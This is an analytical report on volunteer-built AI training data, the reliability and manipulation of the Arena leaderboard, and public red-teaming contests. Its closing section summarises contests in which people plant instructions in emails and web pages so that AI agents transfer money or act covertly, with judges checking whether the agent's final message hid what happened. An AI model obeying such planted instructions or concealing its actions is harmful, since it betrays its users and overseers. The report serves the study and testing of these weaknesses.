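OpenAssistant set out to build a free dataset for training chatbots at a time when a few companies held most of the good data. According to Kilcher and colleagues, the dataset contains 461,292 quality ratings and 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers wrote 152,867 of the messages, and software generated the rest. The project arranged the messages in trees. Each tree starts with a prompt, which can have several competing replies, and each reply can have its own follow-up, so any path down the tree is a conversation.

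The project completed 10,968 trees, which contain 57% of all the messages. Another 52,159 trees still contained only an opening prompt when the project released the data.

Nobody had to finish a whole conversation. The site split the work into single steps, so it lost little when someone left. Under the settings in use when the paper came out, a tree grew like this:

1. A volunteer wrote an opening prompt. This task was so popular that a lottery decided which prompts would continue.
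2. Three volunteers checked the prompt for spam and broken rules.
3. Volunteers wrote competing replies in the role of the assistant, and three people checked each one.
4. Three people ranked the replies.
5. A volunteer wrote a follow-up in the role of the user, and the process repeated until the tree had about nine messages.

The site automatically removed messages that several people flagged as spam, while human moderators handled hate speech, personal information and similar problems. To test the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues used software that scores text for toxicity. Deleted messages averaged 1.4% for sexually explicit content, compared with 0.2% for kept messages, and deleted messages also scored higher in the other five categories. Even the deleted messages had low scores, so moderators probably removed many of them for other reasons, such as factual errors or bad grammar. The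 test can't measure how many bad messages stayed in the dataset.

Volunteers ranked replies by dragging them into order, and the project merged their rankings with a version of ranked pairs. The guidelines told them to rank an honest "I don't know" below a correct answer but above a wrong one. They could also mark every reply as factually incorrect. Arena visitors get no such instructions about what "better" means.

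### Who took part

In the project's survey of 270 contributors on the chat platform Discord, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. About 41% had never contributed to a community project before. The respondents were only 2% of all volunteers, so they may not represent the full pool.

English and Spanish dominate the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to prominent figures in the Spanish machine learning community who promoted the project.

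A few heavy users supplied much of the data, so the effective number of contributors must be well below 13,500. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset probably over-represents these users' values and interests.

### What the models learned

The team first used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. This mostly helped. On a set of common-sense and reading tests, the model Falcon 40B rose from 72.3 to 74.0 after training on only the conversations that volunteers had ranked highest. The smaller Pythia 12B stayed at 60.3 after training on data that included OpenAssistant's. These tests are weak evidence of whether people would like a chatbot's replies.

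Next, the team trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the language model further through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT. The table shows the results for LLaMA 30B.

| Test | Supervised training only | With reinforcement learning | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense and reading | 68.0 | 68.5 | – |
| Chatbot rating, judged by AI | 979 | 1068 | 1110 |
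| OpenAI's general test set | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Writing code | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

The chatbot rating rose a lot, but the coding score fell. OpenAI had reported much more uniform gains.

OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies that other people had written, whereas OpenAI's contractors ranked replies from the company's own model. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this difference was part of the problem. A reward model trained on human replies may learn to give a low score to a lazy one-line answer. During reinforcement learning, however, it has to score a language model's replies, which are more likely to fail in other ways, such as citing an invented source in a fluent paragraph. If its training data contained few mistakes of that kind, it may give the paragraph a high score.

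This explanation is plausible but untested, and the disappointing result isn't good evidence that volunteers rank badly. InstructGPT also used a different base model, prompts and tests. Even perfect rankings of human replies might have produced the same problem. To measure how well volunteers rank, researchers would need to have volunteers and paid annotators rank the same replies from the same model, then train otherwise identical reward models on each group's rankings.

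### Aya and the problem of small languages

Aya was a year-long project, led by the research lab of the AI company Cohere, that included languages commercial datasets neglect. Its volunteers produced 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024, *Aya Dataset*). They wrote about two thirds of the pairs from scratch and edited existing pairs to produce the rest. The project had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries, 68.1% of them male.

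These pairs are examples for a model to imitate, not preference labels, but the project depended on volunteers to review and edit each other's examples, and on others to rate the edits. Volunteers approved of 81% of the original Aya examples they rated, compared with about 50% of those from xP3, an existing multilingual dataset. The raters belonged to the same community as the writers, so the ratings aren't an independent test.

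Halfway through, the organisers added a public score based on these peer ratings. They also encouraged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Contributions then increased and answers became longer. Longer examples also tended to get more approval, with a correlation of 0.27. Long answers may be useful in a language with little online text, but reviewers may also have rewarded length for its own sake.

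Peer review didn't prevent every misunderstanding. One person made 3,684 contributions in three languages but often used a piece of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer, without including an instruction.

The number of examples varied widely by language, with 14,597 in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. The median language had 15 annotators, and in 12 languages the five most active people supplied all the examples. One person wrote all the examples in Zulu, and another wrote all those in Sindhi. With only one volunteer in a language, a project can't use a majority vote or estimate that person's skill from agreement with others. Losing volunteers is also a bigger problem in a small language. Burmese started with 35 motivated volunteers, but contributions suddenly stopped when civil war forced them to withdraw.

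Developers can turn a volunteer's work into many training examples by reusing it as a template. For example, "Summarise this article" can turn a set of news summaries into training examples. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that volunteers' templates supplied 18.9 million examples in 51 languages for training Cohere's multilingual model.

### OpenAssistant against paid datasets

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compares volunteer and paid labels more closely. The researchers, at the chip company NVIDIA, tested a paid dataset of the same name. They trained a separate reward model on each of four datasets, using the same base model, Llama 3 70B. They then measured how often each reward model scored the better of two answers higher on a test called RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in percent.

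| Training data | Judged by | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 79.1 |
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 73.9 |
| HelpSteer | Paid annotators | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 66.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Paid annotators | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.8 |

OpenAssistant beat two paid datasets and lost clearly to the third. Its lead over HH-RLHF came entirely from reasoning, since HH-RLHF was slightly ahead on the average of the other three categories (76.7 to 75.5). But the reasoning score may be unreliable. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that right and wrong answers to RewardBench's maths questions are formatted differently. A reward model could therefore score well by preferring one format, without checking the maths.

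HelpSteer2 had an advantage too, because NVIDIA chose the training settings that worked best for it and used the same settings for the other datasets. HelpSteer2 was also built partly on the volunteers' work, because NVIDIA trained a model on conversations from OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF and used it to write the chatbot's earlier replies in HelpSteer2's longer conversations.

Paying annotators didn't guarantee good labels for HelpSteer2. Their first ratings of how helpful answers were had an agreement of only 0.465 on a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. Agreement rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA and its contractor clarified the instructions, used more annotators per answer and removed people who seemed unreliable. Dropping the most disputed items raised it to 0.791, though part of that increase is automatic because removing disagreements always raises agreement. The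 final dataset left out about half of the annotations.

OpenAssistant removed spam but had no comparable filter for its rankings. HelpSteer2's higher score may therefore be due more to its checks, or to its newer model-written answers, than to paying annotators.

### Training on Arena votes

Arena has released some of its visitors' votes, and researchers have trained models on them. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared 14 preference datasets. They trained all the chatbots from the same 13-billion-parameter model using DPO, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The last column averages the five categories other than safety, including instruction following.

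| Training data | Judged by | Instruction following | Safety | All except safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 44.2 | 91.8 | 49.8 |
| Arena votes, 2023 | Visitors | 50.8 | 67.3 | 52.2 |
| Arena votes, 2024 | Visitors | 50.7 | 58.1 | 50.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 45.4 | 93.1 | 51.1 |
| HelpSteer | Paid annotators | 45.2 | 92.5 | 51.1 |
| UltraFeedback | An AI model | 52.8 | 91.9 | 54.8 |

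Arena votes improved instruction following more than any other human-labelled dataset in the comparison, but greatly reduced safety. Excluding the safety tests, the 2023 votes did slightly better than either paid dataset in the table, and labels from an AI model did better still.

Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena visitors tend to prefer more toxic answers. This fits Movva and colleagues' finding that these visitors strongly disliked refusals. When Ivison and colleagues trained a reward model on the 2023 votes and used it for reinforcement learning, safety still fell, but by less, to 79.4. A developer could reduce the problem by using Arena votes for ordinary questions and getting safety labels from elsewhere.

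Random errors in the votes seem less harmful than a shared dislike of refusals. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the labels in several datasets before training reward models on them. Those trained on Arena votes kept 92% to 95% of their accuracy, while those trained on HH-RLHF kept 79% to 93%. The reversed labels mostly made the reward models less confident, without changing which answer they preferred.

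Some researchers also use Arena to check reward models. *CHARM* (2025) compares chatbots' Arena ratings with the scores that reward models give their answers, and treats scores that are too high relative to those ratings as a bias to correct. This assumes that Arena's visitors are right. A reward model that gave high scores to a cautious chatbot could look biased because visitors dislike refusals.

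### Using expert labels to weight the votes

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Arena votes can teach a model to predict specialists' judgements. The researchers trained small reward models on 155,577 votes, then tested the models on science, maths and coding questions where the preferred answer was determined by qualified annotators or by checking the solution. Four of the seven authors list Arena as an affiliation.

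The researchers measured loss, which is lower when a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability. Giving every answer a 50% chance would produce a loss of 0.693. Ordinary training on the Arena votes did only slightly better, with a loss of 0.663, which is about what a model would get by giving the specialists' choice a 52% chance every time. The model may have been right more often than that, because confident mistakes raise the loss sharply.

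The team then gave each vote its own weight. They trained a reward model, calculated how a small change in each weight would affect its loss on a separate set of 6,796 specialist labels, adjusted the weights and repeated. This reduced the loss on new questions to 0.557, equivalent to giving the preferred answer a 57% chance every time. The votes contained useful information that ordinary training had missed, although finding it took thousands of specialist labels.

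A developer with specialist labels could also train on them directly. In another experiment, the best approach at every budget was to use 250 specialist pairs to set the weights and add the rest to the training data.

One version of the method sets a vote's weight from the text of the question and answers, so it works without information about who voted. That suits a site like Arena, where most people cast only a few votes. But on matters of taste, it could reduce the influence of visitors who disagree with the specialists.

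Driss and colleagues also added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or attackers. These votes did the most harm when there were few genuine votes, and weighting undid the harm in almost all cases.

In another test, 45,000 human votes trained a better reward model than 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, though weighting nearly closed the gap. The test set consisted of Arena votes on difficult questions, which gave the human votes an advantage, so the result mainly shows that Arena votes are useful for predicting other Arena votes.

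### Differences other than pay

| Dataset | Who judged | Who wrote the answers | Judgements per item | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Mostly volunteers | About 3 rankings | Peer review and moderators |
| Arena votes | Site visitors | Many AI models | Usually 1 vote | Detection of bots and attackers |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 paid annotators | Mostly AI models | 3 to 5 ratings | Human reviews, removal of disputed items |
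| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 paid annotators, many of them specialists | 17 AI models | 3 to 5 preferences | Screening, removal of disputed items |

Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe OpenAssistant's data as low quality, partly because its volunteers worked with limited quality controls. They trained standard reward models, which return only a score, on their own data and on three earlier datasets. On RM-Bench, a harder test than RewardBench, the best model trained on their data scored 82.4%, compared with 77.3% for the best of the others. Models that wrote a critique before scoring reached 85.5% with the new data. But none of the three earlier datasets came from volunteers, so the comparison doesn't test their criticism of OpenAssistant.

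Their results do show that paid datasets can have serious weaknesses. Annotators with software engineering experience judged the coding questions in HelpSteer3-Preference, yet a reward model trained only on their labels was right on 54.8% of a small coding test. One trained only on the science and maths labels scored 66.7%. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that this happened because they had asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the test measured only correctness.

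A reward model trained on paid specialists' labels can also learn to favour long answers. The model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference's English general, science and coding labels chose correctly 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For a model trained on the multilingual labels, which a different contractor collected, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two sets also had different questions and languages, so the contractor may not explain the gap.

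## How far can model rankings from open voting be trusted?

Errors in preference votes matter less for ranking models than for training them, because errors that hurt every model equally don't change the order. But a public ranking attracts people who want to influence it. Most of the evidence on both points comes from Arena.

### How Arena works in late 2026

Visitors to Arena learn which two models they compared only after they vote. They can also compare models they pick by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes don't count towards the rankings. People may vote as often as they like.

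Some votes now come from people who didn't ask for a comparison. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen ones. Arena began counting these votes in May. The questions in these chats are longer and harder, but voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the earlier replies in the chat. Arena estimates both biases and removes them from the scores.

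A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually gets more, before Arena lists it. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, though the company may adjust this. Arena reweights the votes so that appearing more often doesn't raise a model's score.

Arena discards votes where an answer revealed the model's name, and since September 2025 it has also discarded votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. When it began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings barely changed. This suggests that the bad votes its filters catch probably weren't determining the order, though the filters may miss others.

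Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). It sells evaluations to customers including the developers it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep large developers happy, but also a reason to protect its reputation for fairness.

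### How well visitors agree with experts

Chiang and colleagues, who built the site, checked its votes against expert judgements in 2024. They asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the same answers from 160 contests between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models, without telling them which model wrote each answer. The students also fact-checked the answers, spending three to five minutes on each pair.

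Visitors' votes matched an individual expert's 73% to 83% of the time. Chiang and colleagues call this high agreement, but GPT-4 Turbo won most of the contests, so two people would often have agreed by chance. The table shows estimates of chance agreement based on GPT-4 Turbo's win rate in each group's votes, assuming for simplicity that every vote named a winner.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
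|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Visitors and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | Visitors and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

These kappas are rough, because real votes include ties and a sample this small could easily put each figure off by 0.2 or more. Still, they suggest that a single visitor's vote is weak evidence of what an expert would choose. The experts didn't always agree with each other much more than they agreed with visitors. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the experts' disagreements to questions without a right answer, and they think visitors agreed with experts less mainly because visitors made mistakes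 or missed factual errors.

The overall result was much more reliable than the individual votes. Visitors gave GPT-4 Turbo an 81% win rate against Llama 2 13B, and the experts gave it 87% and 89%. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, visitors gave it 76% and the experts gave it 83% and 89%. Visitors and experts agreed on which model was better in both comparisons, but these were easy comparisons, and the models at the top of a leaderboard are much closer together.

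### What careless votes do

Visitors gave GPT-4 Turbo smaller leads than the experts did. Careless voting would have this effect, because random votes pull win rates towards 50%. Suppose attentive voters prefer model A to model B 52.5% of the time. If 10% of votes are random, A's win rate falls to 0.9 × 52.5% + 0.1 × 50% = 52.25%. A still leads, but it takes more votes to tell its lead from a tie. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.5/√n for n votes, so a lead of 2.5 points equals two standard errors at 1,600 votes, while a lead of 2.25 points takes about 1,975 votes to reach that threshold.

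| Share of random votes | A's apparent win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.5% | 1,600 |
| 10% | 52.25% | 1,975 |
| 30% | 51.75% | 3,265 |
| 50% | 51.25% | 6,400 |

Even if half of all visitors clicked at random, a site could compensate by collecting four times as many votes, provided the random votes were spread evenly across models. If a newly launched model attracted more random clickers than its rivals, its score would move closer to the middle than theirs, and the ranking could change.

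Coordinated votes are much more damaging because they all favor the same model. If A wins 52.5% of the other votes but 10% of all votes always go to B, A's win rate falls to 0.9 × 52.5%, or 47.25%, putting B ahead. About 5% would erase A's lead, and collecting more votes won't help if the coordinated share stays the same.

Nobody has measured how many Arena votes are careless. If the experts' win rates were correct and random clicking explained the whole difference, 18% of votes in the Llama contests and 27% in the GPT-3.5 contests would have been random. The real share is probably lower, since voters who missed factual errors would also have narrowed the gap between the models.

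Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of about 55,000 Arena votes with random ones and recalculated the ranks of three models. Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama 2 7B stayed at 21st.

Luck probably explains much of the five-place move. When the researchers replaced 5% of the votes, Llama 2 13B fell two places instead of rising. The dataset covered 64 models, so the average model had only about 1,700 contests, and the three test models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes. Many models in the middle of such a list have nearly the same score, so a small change can move one past several others. None of the three test models was near the top, where a change would matter most to developers. The simulation also treated the original votes as correct, although some of them must have been careless.

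### What happens when a few votes disappear

Huang and colleagues searched a set of 57,477 Arena votes for those whose removal would change the ranking most. Removing two of these votes, or 0.003% of the set, put a different model first. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

The researchers ran the same test on other rankings, including professional basketball and tennis. The table shows how many results they had to remove to change who came first.

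| Ranking | Judged by | Results removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Final score | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | An AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Arena for images | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena for web design | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena for web search | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
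| MT-Bench | An AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | Final score | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more stable because it used expert annotators and carefully designed questions. But the top two models on Arena, versions of GPT-4 dated less than three months apart, may have been almost tied, in which case the result is weak evidence about the voters. If a model wins 75% of 4,000 contests, luck alone will typically shift its total by about 27 wins, so a lead that two votes can erase could easily be due to chance.

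The table mostly supports this objection. Removing 0.02% of basketball games changed the top team, even though that ranking involves no voters. Arena's ranking was nearly as fragile when an AI judge replaced the visitors, and MT-Bench's stayed fairly stable when one replaced the experts. The choice of judge therefore seems to matter less than the choice of models and questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the MT-Bench data as about 3,000 votes on six models, which ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA 13B. A ranking of six models that differ widely in strength is more stable than a ranking of dozens of similar ones.

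Bad votes can still decide a near-tie. In both votes that Huang and colleagues removed from Arena, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. An AI judge rated both choices as atypical. The voters may have been careless, or they may have disliked something in GPT-4's answer.

It makes sense to report near-ties as ties. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, based on the range of scores that is plausible given the number of votes. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole range is above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose range reaches above the bottom of its own. Suppose the plausible scores are 1494 to 1506 for model A, 1490 to 1500 for B and 1476 to 1484 for C. A and B each have a spread of 1 to 2, so they are tied, while C is clearly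 third.

Rank spreads don't remove the problem completely. Huang and colleagues also tested rankings based on these spreads, and in some cases dropping a few votes turned a sole leader into a joint one. Wherever the cut-off between "tied" and "ahead" is set, a few votes can move a model that is close to it across. The spreads also cover only random error, not biases that voters share, such as a liking for headings and lists. Arena can adjust its scores for style, but it has to decide which features count as style and which as quality.

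Changes in the voters over time seem to be a smaller problem. Chen and colleagues estimated that the stronger model's share of clear wins changed by 0.00 percentage points a month in 2024 (standard error 0.13), so a drift of up to about 3 points a year is still possible. That could swap two close models, but not put a weak one above a strong one.

Chiang and colleagues expected most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers, and acknowledged that the site measured helpfulness but not safety. A hospital choosing a model for patients would therefore learn little from a ten-place difference on the general leaderboard.

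### Dishonest votes and the defences against them

Several studies have estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change Arena's rankings, with estimates ranging from a few hundred to a few thousand. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that it typically takes roughly a thousand, based on simulations with an offline copy of the leaderboard. Huang and colleagues cite another study in which a few hundred votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks.

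These numbers are small because the effect of dishonest votes depends on how many votes the model has, not on the site's total. Arena can list a new model after 1,000 votes. If honest voters split 500 to 500 on that model, 50 dishonest votes in its favour would raise its win rate from 50% to 52.4%. New models are therefore the easiest to push up or down, and they also attract the most attention.

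Arena's defences before the 2025 study included bot detection, limits on voting speed and checks for malicious users. Its developers worked with the researchers to add more, including logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. The researchers estimated that these measures would make an attack substantially more expensive. However, Zhao and colleagues submitted 100 automated votes in October 2024 despite the bot checks, voting "tie" every time to avoid affecting the rankings.

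Another defence is to look for suspicious voters afterwards. Chiang and colleagues tested a method that compares each of a person's votes with earlier votes on the same two models. A long run of votes for models that usually lose is hard to explain by chance, though a single such vote means little. The method checks each person at randomly chosen points, so dishonest voters can't predict when they will be checked.

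One check for suspicious voters, based on how well their votes agree with other people's, was tested on 25 people whose questions were repetitive or meaningless and 25 who seemed normal. At one setting, it flagged 13 of the suspicious people and one of the normal ones. It missed the other 12 suspicious people, often because they behaved normally some of the time. Like other checks based on agreement, it can also flag honest people with unusual tastes.

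When the 2025 study came out, Arena knew of no real attempts to manipulate its rankings. It has since flagged thousands, including those in Driss and colleagues' experiments. However, the number of flagged votes doesn't show how many the filter misses.

Stronger defences can turn away honest voters. Requiring a login makes it harder for one person to pose as hundreds, but some visitors will leave instead of creating an account, and those who stay may be more enthusiastic about AI than those who leave. A milder option is to let everyone vote but delay publishing a new model's rank until its score is about the same with and without votes from new or unverified accounts.

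### Selective testing by developers

A ranking can mislead even if every voter is careful and honest. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million Arena contests and 243 models. They found that Arena let some large developers test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclosed this.

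The best of many scores usually overstates a model's quality because chance helped it come out on top. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model, each with 1,000 votes and a true win rate of 50%. Each measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the highest of the 27 will typically be about two standard errors too high. The developer could then publish a win rate of 53% for a model whose true rate is 50%.

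Singh and colleagues also found that large developers got far more data from the site than others. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined. This data is valuable for training. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions. Some of that gain may reflect better answers in general, but some probably came from learning what Arena's visitors ask and like.

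The Llama 4 release had already exposed a related problem. Meta's high-scoring entry was customised to appeal to human voters and wasn't the model that the company released. Even if the votes were sincere, they were for a model that the public couldn't use. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's response that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests for review, promised to add the released version and tightened its policy.

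Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. Arena's current policy and changelog show how far it has gone towards meeting them.

| Recommendation | Arena's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Developers can't stop a test of a public model, but can withdraw an unreleased one |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Allows multiple versions, within the system's constraints |
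| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | Retires models for reasons such as age, cost and quality, with no such quota |
| Show models more often where the ranking is uncertain | Usually gives public models an equal chance, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Keeps a public list |

Arena defends private testing by arguing that companies already compare many versions internally, and that its site gives the public a say in which ones they release. It has also made lucky scores less of a problem. When a developer releases a model it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. In the example of 27 equal versions, new votes would gradually bring the winner back towards 50%.

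Private testing also gives developers an advantage that new votes won't remove. If the 27 versions differ in style, a developer can pick the one Arena's visitors like best, and that version will keep winning after its release. Its score will accurately describe those visitors' preferences, but a rival that could test only one version may rank lower without being any less capable.

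## Can volunteers be relied on to find failures in AI systems?

Volunteers can be good at red teaming even if most of them find nothing. If 999 volunteers fail to break a model and one succeeds, the developer still learns about a flaw it can fix. It loses little more than the time it takes to check the other 999 volunteers' reports. A majority vote would be the wrong way to combine these results, because the developer would conclude that the model has no flaw.

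Volunteers are much better suited to finding failures than to judging borderline cases or measuring how often a model fails. Someone still has to confirm that a reported failure is real and harmful, and the developer may also want to know how common it is.

### The chance that somebody finds a flaw

If participant i has probability pᵢ of finding a particular flaw, and everyone works independently, the chance that at least one person finds it is

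P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means multiplying the terms for all participants together. The product is the chance that everybody misses the flaw. For 1,000 volunteers who each have a 0.1% chance of finding it, the product is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.37, so the crowd has a 63% chance of success. Ten experts with a 5% chance each have a 40% chance of success. It would take 513 of the volunteers to match them.

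A group with the same average skill is more likely to find a failure if that skill is spread unevenly. If one of the ten experts had a 50% chance and the other nine had none, their average would still be 5%, but the group's chance would rise from 40% to 50%. Differences in skill can be large. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a report from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes an app that revealed protected data immediately in Khmer, but only after more than an hour and 58 techniques in English. One Khmer speaker may therefore be more useful for finding such a flaw than many experts who test only in English.

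The crowd's 63% assumes that all 1,000 volunteers take part and think independently. The table shows what happens to the figure when they don't.

| Situation | Chance that the crowd finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 work independently | 63% |
| Half of all flaws are invisible to this crowd, and the rest are twice as easy to find | 43% |
| 600 people leave before trying anything | 33% |
| Everyone stays, but they try only 300 different ideas between them | 26% |

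Experts can share blind spots too, but this reduces their chance of finding a flaw less than it does for volunteers. If all ten experts were blind to half of the flaws, but each expert were twice as likely to find any of the others, the group's chance of finding a given flaw would fall from 40% to 33%.

Volunteers may drop out or miss some kinds of failure. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find innocent-looking requests that make image generators produce harmful pictures. Of the 214 people who tried it, only 88 submitted anything. Website statistics suggest that over 70% of participants were in North America or Europe and almost none were in Africa, so they may have missed images that would offend people there.

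### What public exercises have produced

The best-known public exercise took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Contestants had 50 minutes and could choose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to make a mistake in arithmetic, and seven judges scored their submissions, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give an acceptance rate of 45%, but their totals work out to 42%, possibly because some submissions had not yet been graded.

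Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests with cash prizes in which people attack AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or buying things. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest in spring 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later three-week contest about malicious instructions in material that agents read, such as emails and web pages. Gray Swan kept repeating that contest until at least August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

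| Exercise | People | Entries | Confirmed | Judges | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 6,384 submissions | 2,702 | Seven people | Three graphics cards worth $4,500 each |
| Adversarial Nibbler, 2023 | 88 | 1,518 submissions | About 1,070 | Five professional raters per image | Leaderboard, chance to publish |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 | AI, with experts for appeals | $171,800 |
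| Gray Swan, later contest | 464 | 67,634 submissions | 8,648 | Software checks and an AI judge | $40,000 |

In both Gray Swan contests, the prizes came to about $86 per entrant, though most people probably won nothing.

A few people can supply a large share of the results. One person submitted about 37% of the Adversarial Nibbler entries, so the effective number of contributors can't have been higher than about seven. The organisers of the later Gray Swan contest removed only exact copies, and one person supplied 63 nearly identical successful attacks. Together, these worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. That person found a weakness that many models share, which is very useful to know, but counting it as 63 discoveries would be misleading.

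A 2024 exercise in Singapore came close to comparing volunteers with experts, which none of these contests did. In the first stage, 54 experts in linguistics, sociology and cultural studies looked for biased answers about social groups in their own countries. They found 1,335 failures, or about 25 each, according to Campaign Asia. More than 300 people then tried the same kind of task online and made 3,104 submissions. Judges confirmed 1,887 of these, or about six per person.

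The online group found more in total, while the experts found more per person. But according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, the online stage lasted 12 days and covered seven countries instead of nine, so the two stages aren't directly comparable. The totals also don't show how many different flaws each group found, which would be the best measure of success.

### Confirming a reported failure

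Success is easy to confirm when it leaves a clear trace. If the task is to make an agent transfer money, software can check whether the agent did so. Most scenarios in the later Gray Swan contest combined a check like this with an AI judge, which assessed whether the agent's final message hid what had happened.

With so many submissions, even a small error rate can produce many false successes. If the judges had wrongly accepted 1% of failed attacks, about 600 of the 8,648 successes would be false. The spring 2025 contest let people appeal to human experts, but appeals mostly correct wrongful rejections, since few contestants will challenge a decision in their favour.

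A real failure may also be hard to repeat. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many didn't work again. An unreliable attack can still be dangerous, because one that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. But a developer needs to know whether a failure is a rare error or a systematic flaw.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at DEF CON 2024 in which 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. The judges sent most of the reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed a single example of a known problem. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so people couldn't hide the attempts in which the model behaved well. Spot checks caught several reports whose claims didn't match the data.

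Borderline harm is much harder to judge than a money transfer. The table shows how many Adversarial Nibbler images the participants and the professional raters put in each category. The raters labelled every image, so their count can be higher than the participants'.

| Type of harm | Participants | At least one of five raters | At least three of five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
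| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |

The raters largely agreed with participants about sexual images but hardly ever about stereotypes. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap, because the raters passed checks on images with expected answers. Participants may have reported too much, but the raters could also have missed stereotypes about groups they didn't know well. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that the 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the participants.

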